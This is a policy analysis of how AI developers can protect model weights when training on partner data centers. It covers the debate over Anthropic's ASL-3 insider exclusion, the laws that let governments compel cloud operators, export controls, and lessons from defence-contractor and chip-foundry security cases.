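In May 2025, Anthropic adopted protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for its new model Claude Opus 4. They were meant to make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy listed corporate espionage teams and internal employees among the attackers it covered. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but that month Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated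 insider". The footnote defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the company's reasons in its list of past changes. ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger that many people would use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get one by tricking the public version than through theft, and that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft made little difference to the risk. These reasons concern public safety, so a developer mainly worried about losing a commercial secret to a competitor can take little comfort from them.

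Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own security policy. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude in many of their data centers, could each have one. A team with a senior executive's backing could reach the machines there, alter the access records and, given enough time with the hardware, extract the weights. Habryka estimated only about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider this worth the risk within a year, but the policy listed kinds of attacker without specifying how motivated they had to be. He took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic, so in his view the amended footnote didn't exclude a cloud company's staff.

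Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for any partner. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton also wrote privately that the May amendment answered the objection.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, defended a broader meaning of "insider". Security specialists often use the word for anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and he pointed to a similar US government definition. Such people are hard to defend against for much the same reasons in any company. He was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists obtaining models at this level of capability, and he didn't think the chance that a large cloud company might steal them added much to that danger. On this view, Habryka's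 scenario was outside the policy's scope.

The two men then found that they had read the footnote differently. Habryka took Karnofsky's definition to include some 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with permission to use the weights, and didn't know why the footnote referred to "systems". He therefore counted partners' staff who can reach the machines, but have no permission to use the weights, among the attackers that Anthropic does protect against. The protection seemed adequate to him, but he said that the decision wasn't his and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners.

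Habryka thought this revived the original objection, since most data center managers would fall into that group. Another participant replied that well-run clouds are built to keep their own staff out of customers' machines. Amazon's Nitro servers, for instance, give its employees no way to log in to a customer's machine, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim when it reviewed the design. Such a design protects well against an executive who orders someone to log in and copy the model, but less well against someone who attaches equipment to the hardware, as researchers did in the physical attacks of 2025.

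The wording partly supports each side. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation of the amendment also refers to employees, which favours Habryka. But the definition depends on access to systems, and an operator's technician who is allowed to open the servers seems to meet it, which favours excluding that technician. Karnofsky's later reading, based on permission to use the weights, has less support in the text.

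Anthropic has since rewritten the policy without settling the question. In Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it neither defines "insider" nor mentions compute providers' staff. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still includes corporate espionage among the threats the company protects against and excludes sophisticated insiders under the old definition. According to rud.is, the August report keeps that exclusion and adds that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders. The August report also warns that the attack surface grows as Anthropic adds computing power from providers with uneven security.

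Version 3.4 recommends a much higher standard for developers of AI that can automate research. They should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone.

A consortium could avoid the ambiguity by replacing the word "insider" in its agreement with a list of the groups that have access, identified by job and employer. For each group, the agreement could state whether the safeguards should stop a person acting alone, two people working together, or a whole team following its employer's orders. Vetting would not stop such a team, because its members may be honest and loyal employees. Two-person approval helps against the team only if the second person works for a different employer.

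## Which governments can reach each site

Employees may copy the weights on their employer's orders, and a government may have forced the employer to give those orders. Every operator has to obey the government of the country where its machines are, and often other governments as well.

A developer wants courts that can punish a thief, but usually doesn't want the state to be able to compel an operator. Both powers come with a country's jurisdiction, meaning the reach of its courts and agencies. Choosing a country with effective courts doesn't prevent compulsion, because those courts also enforce the state's orders.

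### What happens when a consortium adds countries

As an illustration, suppose an American developer places replicas with three operators.

| Site | Who runs it | Governments with power over someone who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | An American company | United States |
| Norway | A subsidiary of a British company | Norway, United Kingdom |
| Abu Dhabi | An Emirati company with remote administrators in India | United Arab Emirates, India |

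The Texas site exposes the model to one government, and the three sites together expose it to five. Any of the five could obtain the whole model from a single replica.

A legal remedy covers the whole consortium only if every country involved will enforce it. A developer that wins damages for theft needs a court to enforce the judgment where the thief keeps its money. The United States has signed the 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments but has not ratified it, so enforcing an American judgment abroad depends on each country's own rules.

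Arbitration comes closest to reaching every site, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce the decisions of private tribunals with few exceptions. But the consortium's contract and a tribunal's decisions bind only the companies that signed the contract.

Criminal law has similar gaps. US trade-secret law covers thefts abroad if the thief is American or part of the scheme took place in the United States, but someone still has to arrest the suspect. France, for example, doesn't extradite its own citizens to the United States, although it can try them itself.

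If the model is split so that each country hosts only one shard, no single host government can obtain the whole model from the operators in its territory. Allied governments might cooperate, however, and the developer's own government can approach the developer directly, which probably holds the assembled model.

### Four laws that compel operators

| Law | Whom it binds | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
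|---|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act | Communications and cloud companies that US courts can reach | Criminal evidence | In force |
| Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | The same kinds of company and, since 2024, others with access to their equipment | Intelligence on foreigners abroad | Repealed, but existing orders still bind |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | "Telecommunications operators", broadly defined | National security, serious crime | In force, amended in 2024 |
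| China's National Intelligence Law | All organisations and citizens | "National intelligence work" | In force |

**The CLOUD Act.** This 2018 law settled that American warrants can reach data stored abroad. To get a warrant, prosecutors must show probable cause that the communications they want contain evidence of a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that a company must then provide any such data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. An American operator therefore can't keep a replica from American courts by moving it to Norway.

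The CLOUD Act doesn't define "possession, custody, or control", as *Defining the Scope of Possession, Custody, or Control* (2020) points out. An operator that rents out bare metal owns the servers but has no login, so it could plausibly hand over encrypted disks and argue that it controls nothing else. The Act gives prosecutors no new power to make a company decrypt data, so a developer that keeps the keys to its checkpoints is in a fairly strong position.

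It is also unclear whether the law covers weights. It applies to computing services offered "to the public", so it might not apply to an operator that serves only the consortium. Its drafters had emails and customer records in mind, but the older statute it amends also covers material a provider creates by processing what a customer sent, which could include trained weights. Prosecutors would rarely want weights, except perhaps in a case against the developer.

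Other governments worry about the law more than this suggests. TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats in November 2026 to push back against foreign concerns about it. EconoTimes (2026), summarising a Reuters report, adds that diplomats have until December 19 to raise the matter. The EU is considering a four-tier scheme for cloud services in sensitive government work, and Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) says no US provider can legally meet the scheme's standards. A private training run would be outside that scheme, but the EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. An American operator with a site in France could therefore receive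 a US order to disclose data that European law requires it to withhold.

**Section 702** is an intelligence power that doesn't depend on a crime. Once a year, the government asks a secret court to approve its procedures. It can then order companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US government watchdog, puts the number of targets in 2025 at about 350,000.

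In 2022 the secret court ruled that a company that had received such an order didn't meet the law's definition of a provider, and an appeals court agreed. The New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned a data center. In April 2024, Congress extended the definition to any service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centers. A company that supplies only the building and power could now qualify if its staff can reach the machines.

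Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the change lets the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies. The Justice Department had promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, and it has told PCLOB that it is keeping the promise. The promise may reassure hotels and office landlords, but if the newspaper's account is right, the company in the case was a data center operator, so the promise does not protect data center operators.

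The US government can't use section 702 to target an American developer, because the law forbids targeting Americans or American companies anywhere. A foreign developer training in the United States has less protection, though to target it, the government would have to expect it to hold intelligence of a kind the court had approved. Agencies also select what they collect by identifiers such as email addresses, a method that suits messages better than a file of several terabytes. The more realistic danger is that an operator might have to give an agency secret access to its equipment because of another customer, and the developer wouldn't know about it.

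Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but orders already issued under it bind companies until those orders run out, and the court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that surveillance can continue until March 2027. Supporters want to revive the law through the annual defence bill but had not succeeded as of November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). One bill before Congress would renew the law unchanged, and another would narrow its definition of a provider. If neither passes, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A developer planning a training run for early 2027 can't know which rules will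 apply by the time it ends.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act applies more directly to machines. An "equipment interference" warrant allows an agency to hack or tamper with equipment to obtain communications or "any other information", which would include model weights. A minister and a senior judge must both approve the warrant. Telecommunications operators must help if this is reasonably practicable. The definition of an operator covers anyone who controls a data network that is partly in the UK or controlled from there. It would probably cover the Norwegian site in the illustration if its British parent ran the network from London.

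The government can also issue a secret notice that requires an operator to maintain the ability to assist, including by removing encryption that the operator applied. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users in February 2025, after press reports that it had received such a notice. An operator can't remove encryption if only the developer holds the keys, but a developer that offers services in the UK might receive a notice itself.

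Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support national intelligence work and keep it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that support, and neither article requires a court's approval. Chinese officials say the law doesn't oblige companies to break other countries' laws, and lawyers disagree about how much it adds to powers the state already had. Either way, a company in China has no independent court where it could realistically challenge a request.

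US export rules keep the most advanced chips out of China, so a consortium is unlikely to have a site there. Chinese law matters more for a Chinese-owned operator elsewhere, or for an employee whose family lives in China. Excluding every Chinese citizen would be illegal in many countries, and it would miss people of other nationalities whom Chinese agencies had recruited. Giving fewer people access reduces the risk from employees of any nationality.

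### When the host government is the attacker

Governments may also act outside the laws above, which at least require paperwork. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state trying to steal weights in secret. It expects companies to have a "significantly harder time" protecting weights than its discussion implies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. RAND also includes military takeover in its list of attack methods.

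RAND's warning makes the security levels a less reliable guide to foreign sites. Many of the measures work by delaying an intruder until someone raises the alarm. A host government controls the police who would respond, and it may also control the operator's permits and power supply. The site's guards will also admit officials who have a warrant. Two sites in different countries can therefore offer very different protection even if their SL4 safeguards are identical.

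Democracies also use their power over AI companies at home. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled access to both models the same day, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and restored it on July 1.

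The government didn't ask for the weights, so the letter was nothing like theft. But a similar letter during a consortium's training run would cut off every foreign site and every foreign technician at the domestic sites. An essay for the Harvard Law Review questions whether export law allowed the letter, since it targeted the models rather than particular outputs. Lawfare notes that the government reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. A developer can't plan around an order that may apply only to it and whose legal basis courts haven't tested.

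### Export controls and membership

Export controls also determine who can join a consortium, because almost every operator depends on chips covered by American rules. The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule should stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries (BIS 2026).

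Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training site uses.

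The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A consortium that trains with replicas looks a lot like this. Suppose three members each rent the equivalent of 300 H100s to Chinese companies. Each would account for 4.7 million units, well below the limit, but together they would reach 14.2 million. It isn't clear whether BIS would combine the totals of independent operators, and it is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Until BIS clarifies this, a developer should ask each operator how much computing power it sells to such customers, and whether it can keep those machines off the consortium's network.

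The rule also restores licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In those five, it exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters, so an American-owned site in Malaysia will be easier to equip than a Malaysian-owned one. This pushes a consortium towards American owners, who all answer to the same government even if their sites are on different continents.

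For now, sending weights to a foreign site generally doesn't need a licence of its own. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for exporting some closed weights, but the government never enforced it, and the new rule formally removes the category covering those weights. The letter to Anthropic shows how quickly a single company's position can change.

### Promises between governments

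Governments can attach conditions to chip exports, and the best-known examples involve the United Arab Emirates. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company. The two companies worked with the US and Emirati governments to develop what they called an intergovernmental assurance agreement, which included commitments on security and on who could use the technology. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

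Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 under their agreement and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it wouldn't have to rely on Emirati courts. Microsoft could also pursue G42's assets in other countries. A consortium could include the same terms in its contracts with every foreign operator.

Such a promise is much weaker against the host state. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so he holds senior posts in both the company and the government that might compel it. A London tribunal can fine G42 but can't punish an Emirati intelligence agency. The main sanction is that the United States could stop sending chips, which would hurt the UAE because it has invested so heavily in AI. That works only if the US government discovers the breach and cares more about it than about its other business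 with the UAE, and a developer controls neither. Neither the full terms nor any independent test of the security commitments is public.

### Different limits on background checks

Host countries also limit how far an operator can vet its staff, so checks as thorough as those in the draft SL5 standard may be illegal in some of them.

In the UK, most private employers can obtain only a basic criminal record certificate, which leaves out convictions that the law treats as spent. EU data protection law lets a private employer process criminal records only where EU or national law specifically allows it. In the United States, an employer needs a person's written permission before buying a background report on them. California also bars most employers from asking about convictions before making a conditional offer, and from using credit reports for most jobs.

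A common standard for the consortium can therefore require only the checks that the strictest country permits, unless the developer accepts deeper checks at some sites than at others. A technician with a clean certificate from one country may also have a conviction in another that the certificate doesn't show. Government clearances don't solve this, because one country doesn't automatically recognize another's clearance.

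### What the developer still owes the public

A developer that uses someone else's machines still has its own legal duties to protect the weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". This clearly covers an operator's technician, whether or not the technician counts as an insider.

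SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer could comply by honestly describing modest protection. Theft alone doesn't trigger the duty to report a critical safety incident, since the law's definition covers stolen weights only if death or injury results.

The EU asks for more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure", whoever owns that infrastructure. The code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, gives the details:

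- The developer states which attackers its security should stop, including insiders.
- It keeps a record of every device and location that holds the weights.
- It encrypts stored weights and uses confidential computing during processing where appropriate.
- It restricts physical access to data centers and has them inspected for unauthorised people and devices.
- It arranges background checks for employees and contractors who could get at the weights.
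- It reports a serious security breach, such as stolen weights, within five days of learning of it.

When another company runs the site, almost every item depends on that operator. A developer can't meet the five-day deadline if the operator takes a month to report a break-in, so the developer has to pass these duties on by contract. The 'where appropriate' wording allows training on chips without confidential computing, but the developer would have to justify that choice. From August 2026, the Act provides for fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which gives a developer a reason to ask about matters it might otherwise leave to the operator.

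### Whether one trusted country is enough

A developer could avoid much of this by choosing only domestic operators with domestic owners and administrators. One court system could then order all of them to stop using a stolen model, and the developer could get that injunction in days because no foreign court would need to recognise it. One set of rules would govern vetting, and no foreign government could lawfully order a site to hand over the weights.

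How much moving operators lowers the risk depends on how much of the risk comes from foreign governments' orders. Suppose five operators in five foreign countries each have the usual assumed 2 percent yearly risk, of which 0.3 percentage points come from the host government. Moving all five to a country whose government poses no threat would lower the total yearly risk from 9.6 to 8.2 percent. These figures are illustrative, but the host government's share would have to be far larger for location to matter more than ordinary security.

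Foreign states can still recruit staff. Linwei Ding took Google's files while employed in the United States, and no change of location would have prevented it. Hackers don't need to enter the country. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. American jurisdiction made some of these attacks easier to investigate but didn't stop them.

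The host government also remains a risk, and concentrating the sites in one country increases its power. This changes little with replicas, since a government needs only one site anyway, but it matters a great deal with shards. If the government had a 0.3 percent yearly chance of ordering every operator to hand over its part, the risk of losing the whole model would rise from about 0.2 to 0.5 percent. If the sites were spread across five countries that don't cooperate, all five governments would have to give the same order.

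A developer that trusts its own government and fears foreign ones should therefore keep its operators at home. One that fears its own government gains something from placing shards abroad only if it also keeps the assembled model, and the people who can assemble it, out of that government's reach, which no American frontier developer can do.

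## How defence contractors and chip manufacturers share secrets

The US government gives secret plans to thousands of private companies because they build its aircraft, ships and software. Rival chip designers send their blueprints to the same factory. In both cases the companies doing the work have to read the secrets, just as an operator's machines have to read a model's weights. Both arrangements have lasted for decades and rely mostly on rules.

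### The National Industrial Security Program

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP) governs American companies that handle classified information. A 1993 executive order created it to replace separate schemes at different agencies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, oversees 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. A company joins in stages:

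1. A government agency or a contractor already in the programme sponsors the company by showing that it needs classified information for its work.
2. DCSA examines the company's ownership, record and leadership. The most senior manager, the security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme each need a personal clearance.
3. If foreigners own or influence the company, it has to accept limits on their control.
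4. A company that will keep classified material on site sets up secure storage and gets DCSA's approval for its computer systems.
5. DCSA inspects the site from time to time and can withdraw the clearance.

Employees who see the material need government clearances of their own and a work reason to see that particular item.

The limits on foreign owners depend on how much control they have. A board resolution excluding the investor from classified work may be enough if it has a small stake and no board seat. If the investor has board seats, a committee of cleared American directors oversees that work. A foreign majority owner may have to transfer its voting rights to cleared Americans and keep little more than the profits.

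A consortium could copy this by contract, requiring an operator to put its data centers under a separate board whose members the developer approves, and barring the parent company from giving orders to staff there. It could also separate an operator's hosting business from its own AI lab in this way, which would help with suppliers such as SpaceX and Google that train competing models. The contract would be weaker than the government's version because a developer can't take away an operator's right to do other secret work.

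Inspection is the weakest part of the programme. It has far more sites than inspectors can visit, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| NISP, fiscal year 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Companies' sites with clearance | More than 12,500 |
| DCSA's field staff for industrial security | 329 |
| Spending on industrial security | $163 million |
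| Security reviews completed | 4,634 |
| Security violations on record | 815 |
| Weaknesses still open in September | 1,032 |

Defense Department guidance generally calls for a security review of each contractor site every 12 or 18 months. At the 2025 pace, the average site would wait about 2.7 years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts the reviews, asked for more than 400 extra staff in 2023, but the department had not acted on the request by September 2025. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year a review is late. The true effect may be larger, because DCSA tries to visit the riskiest sites first, so the late ones should be safer than average.

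The 815 violations amount to about one for every 15 sites. Nearly 60 percent were "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. Contractors reported most of the violations themselves. Self-reporting is valuable because inspectors would have missed many of these mistakes, but it doesn't expose people who steal information deliberately. Edward Snowden, who copied files from the National Security Agency in 2013, worked for a cleared contractor and had a top-secret clearance.

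A consortium could inspect its sites much more thoroughly than DCSA, whose budget comes to about $13,000 per site per year. If, for example, a developer spent 0.1% of a $1 billion contract on inspection, it would have $1 million for that operator, more than 70 times as much. With five operators to inspect instead of DCSA's 12,500 sites, it could keep inspectors at every one.

### From self-declared scores to outside assessors

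Much military information, such as technical drawings of parts, is sensitive but not classified. Contractors that hold it on their own systems must meet 110 security requirements published by NIST. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) explains that the Defense Department had relied on contractors' own statements that they met these requirements and had sent government assessors only in some cases.

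Each contractor scored itself, starting with 110 points and subtracting one, three or five for most requirements it had not met, so the lowest possible score was −203. In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. According to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, a consultant the company hired in July 2022 put the actual score at −142 and found 78 percent of the required measures missing. The company left the false score in place until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, according to Mondaq's *For Better or MORSE*. It agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025.

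LOGZONE, a logistics company with two Navy contracts, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) calls the difference between LOGZONE's own score and the government's "dramatic". MORSECORP's error of 246 points shows how wrong a self-declared score can be without the customer noticing, but it is weak evidence about the average contractor, because cases that reach a settlement are likely to be among the worst.

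The MORSECORP case began with a whistleblower. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A consortium agreement could offer similar rewards to operators' staff who report false security claims. It should also require assessors to send their results directly to the developer, since MORSECORP knew its real score for 11 months before correcting the record.

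The Department of Defense began adding the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to contracts in November 2025. CMMC requires outside checks for the more sensitive work. Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards* describes the upper-level assessments.

| Level | What the contractor handles | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
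| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | The contractor or an outside firm, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | The most valuable unclassified information | An outside firm for Level 2, then the government for 24 further requirements, every three years |

The assessors also need to be checked. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) reports an inspector general's finding that the department had not effectively carried out its own procedures for checking that assessment firms were eligible before authorising them. CMMC is also too new to have a track record of preventing theft. The move away from self-assessment is good evidence that a large customer found self-assessment inadequate, but it does not yet show that certification works better.

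### The theft from an Australian subcontractor

In October 2017, Australian officials disclosed that an intruder had stolen about 30 gigabytes of restricted military data from an aerospace engineering firm with 50 employees. The files covered the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a guided bomb kit and several Australian naval ships. The data were commercially sensitive but not classified, the kind of material that CMMC now covers in the United States.

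Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, described the investigation at a conference. iTnews' *Hacked Aussie Defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans* and Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack* report what he said. The firm was four levels of subcontracting below the main contractors, and its only IT employee had been in the job for nine months.

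The intruder got in around mid-July 2016 through an internet-facing helpdesk server with a flaw that had been known for about a year. From there the intruder obtained an administrator password that worked on every machine in the company. The firm had no regular schedule for installing security fixes and no separate network zone for internet-facing machines. Some of its online services still had their factory passwords, such as "admin" for the user "admin".

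The intruder began copying data about two weeks after the break-in. They compressed the 30 gigabytes into two files disguised as pictures, put them on one of the firm's web servers and downloaded them as ordinary web traffic. The 2 TB model in the earlier example is about 67 times as large, so the same method would be easier to spot unless the site already sends out terabytes of updates every hour.

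Nobody at the firm noticed the intrusion. A partner organisation had known about it since July but took until early November to get legal permission to tell the Australians. The intruder was still active then, according to the official account quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers go after Australian ICT, managed services providers*. When investigators arrived at the firm, staff phoned the agencies' hotlines to check who they were, and the people answering both hotlines said it was a scam. A consortium could reduce the legal delay by having every member consent to sharing warnings before training starts, and avoid the confusion over investigators' identities by agreeing in advance who will call whom.

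The firm had passed an American vetting scheme for companies that handle military technology. Clarke said the application was usually two or three pages long and contained only basic questions about security. He expected the Australian government to start naming specific safeguards in its contracts.

Attackers have good reason to look for such companies, which can be the weakest link even when they are several contracts away from the owner of the secret. ACSC (2017), the Australian Cyber Security Centre's annual threat report, found that as main targets became harder to break into, attackers turned to those targets' suppliers. It describes an intruder who got into a construction company's systems through an account the company had created for its IT provider, and warns that one compromised provider can give attackers access to many customers' networks.

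The Australian firm needed the plans to do its engineering work, but the companies that repair a data center's cooling or clean its floors never need the weights, so a consortium's developer can forbid any copy below the first tier. Firms that manage an operator's machines remotely are the exception. ACSC rates the risk as low when such a firm's staff work inside the customer's network with no connection back to their own company, and as extreme when the firm has full access to that network from outside.

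### Rival chip designers at one foundry

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes advanced chips for Nvidia and Apple, as AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) notes. The designer sends a file that describes every layer of the chip, and the foundry turns the layers into masks, which work like stencils for printing the pattern onto silicon. The foundry can't make masks from an encrypted design, so the designer has to trust it with the unencrypted file.

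TSMC sells no chips of its own design, so it has little use for a customer's secrets, and it would lose a great deal if customers thought it leaked them. Suppose a foundry has ten customers that each bring in $1 billion of profit a year, and someone offers it $1 billion for one customer's design. If there is a 30 percent chance that the others find out, and half of all customers would then leave for three years, the expected loss is $4.5 billion. For an operator with only one developer as a customer, the expected loss on the same assumptions is $0.45 billion, so it would profit from selling.

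The protection is therefore strongest at operators that host several rival developers and build no models of their own, and weaker at those that also build models. Samsung, for example, makes chips for other companies and also sells phones. Apple began moving its main phone chips from Samsung to TSMC in 2014, while Apple and Samsung were fighting in court over phone designs. Price and technology also mattered, so it is hard to tell how much of the move was about trust. The protection also depends on customers being able to switch suppliers, which is hard in chipmaking because Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips and redesigning a chip for another foundry takes a long time.

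A foundry's employees may sell or give away secrets even when the foundry wants to keep them. In the best-known recent case, the secrets were TSMC's own. The engineer Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which supplies TSMC with equipment. From the second half of 2023, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). He wanted to help his new employer win orders for etching machines.

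Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*, reports that the files left TSMC largely as photographs and internal monitoring eventually detected unusual access to them. TSMC went to the authorities on July 8, 2025, at least 18 months after the requests began. A Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee deleted some of the images, but investigators still found TSMC secrets in the company's cloud storage.

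| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, former TSMC engineer | 10 years in prison |
| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC engineer | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun, TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping, TSMC engineer | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee | 10 months, suspended, for destroying evidence |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended if it paid TSMC and the treasury the same total |

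Taiwan's Supreme Court made the two longest sentences final on July 30, 2026, while Lu was still appealing, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. The court punished Tokyo Electron Taiwan for failing to supervise Chen Li-ming properly, without needing to find that its managers had ordered the theft. The penalty was tiny for a group with annual sales of around $16 billion, and TSMC settled with the company. Few firms make chipmaking equipment, and few own enough chips for frontier training, so a developer might also find it hard to drop an operator after a leak.

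In the same month, prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing technology to take to China, according to Chen (2026) in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, describes a former deputy manager accused of copying 21 confidential documents.

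Both cases, like Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, involve documents, so they provide little evidence of how easily someone could steal weights. They also provide little evidence of how well a foundry keeps one customer's information from another, because neither involves a customer's design.

### What carries over to a consortium

| Feature | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|
| Checking a site before any secret arrives | Yes. The developer can hold back the weights until the site passes |
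| Limiting the owner's control of a site | Yes, by contract |
| Regular inspection | Yes, and a consortium can do more of it |
| Giving each company only the part it needs | Only if the developer splits the model |
| Losing all government work after a serious breach | No, though several developers could refuse to use the same operator if competition law allowed it |
| Many rival customers who would leave after a leak | Only at operators that host several developers |
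| Secrets that are hard to use once stolen | No |

The last row weakens the comparison most. Fortune (2017) reports that experts allege earlier thefts of F-35 data helped China design its J-20 and J-31 fighters. Even if they are right, China had to develop engines, build factories and test the aircraft. The J-31 first flew in 2012, and China did not unveil the J-35A, the version for its air force, until November 2024. A stolen chip layout is also hard to use, because its designers drew it for one foundry's process and another foundry would have to redo much of the work.

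Anyone with suitable chips can run stolen weights, and every operator in a consortium has those chips. A defence ministry that discovers a theft may have years to change its designs or tactics before it faces a copy, while an AI developer may have hours before someone is running its model. The same rate of leaks would therefore harm a developer more.

The foundry is also a poor guide to the danger of adding operators, because a new customer doesn't create another copy of anyone else's design. A consortium that trains with replicas places copies of the owner's model with many companies. The NISP is a closer comparison, since one government shares its secrets with thousands of contractors, but each contractor normally gets only the documents for its own work. Even the small Australian firm, which held data on at least five programmes, had far less than the full plans for an F-35.

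Neither system has a reliable count of thefts from which to estimate the yearly risk at each site. The Australians learned of their theft from a partner, and could tell what had been taken only because a command happened to survive in a server's memory. Clarke said his team often finishes an investigation without knowing what, if anything, the intruder took. No large leak of a customer's design from TSMC to a rival is publicly known, which is encouraging, but a foundry and its customer would both have reasons to keep one secret.

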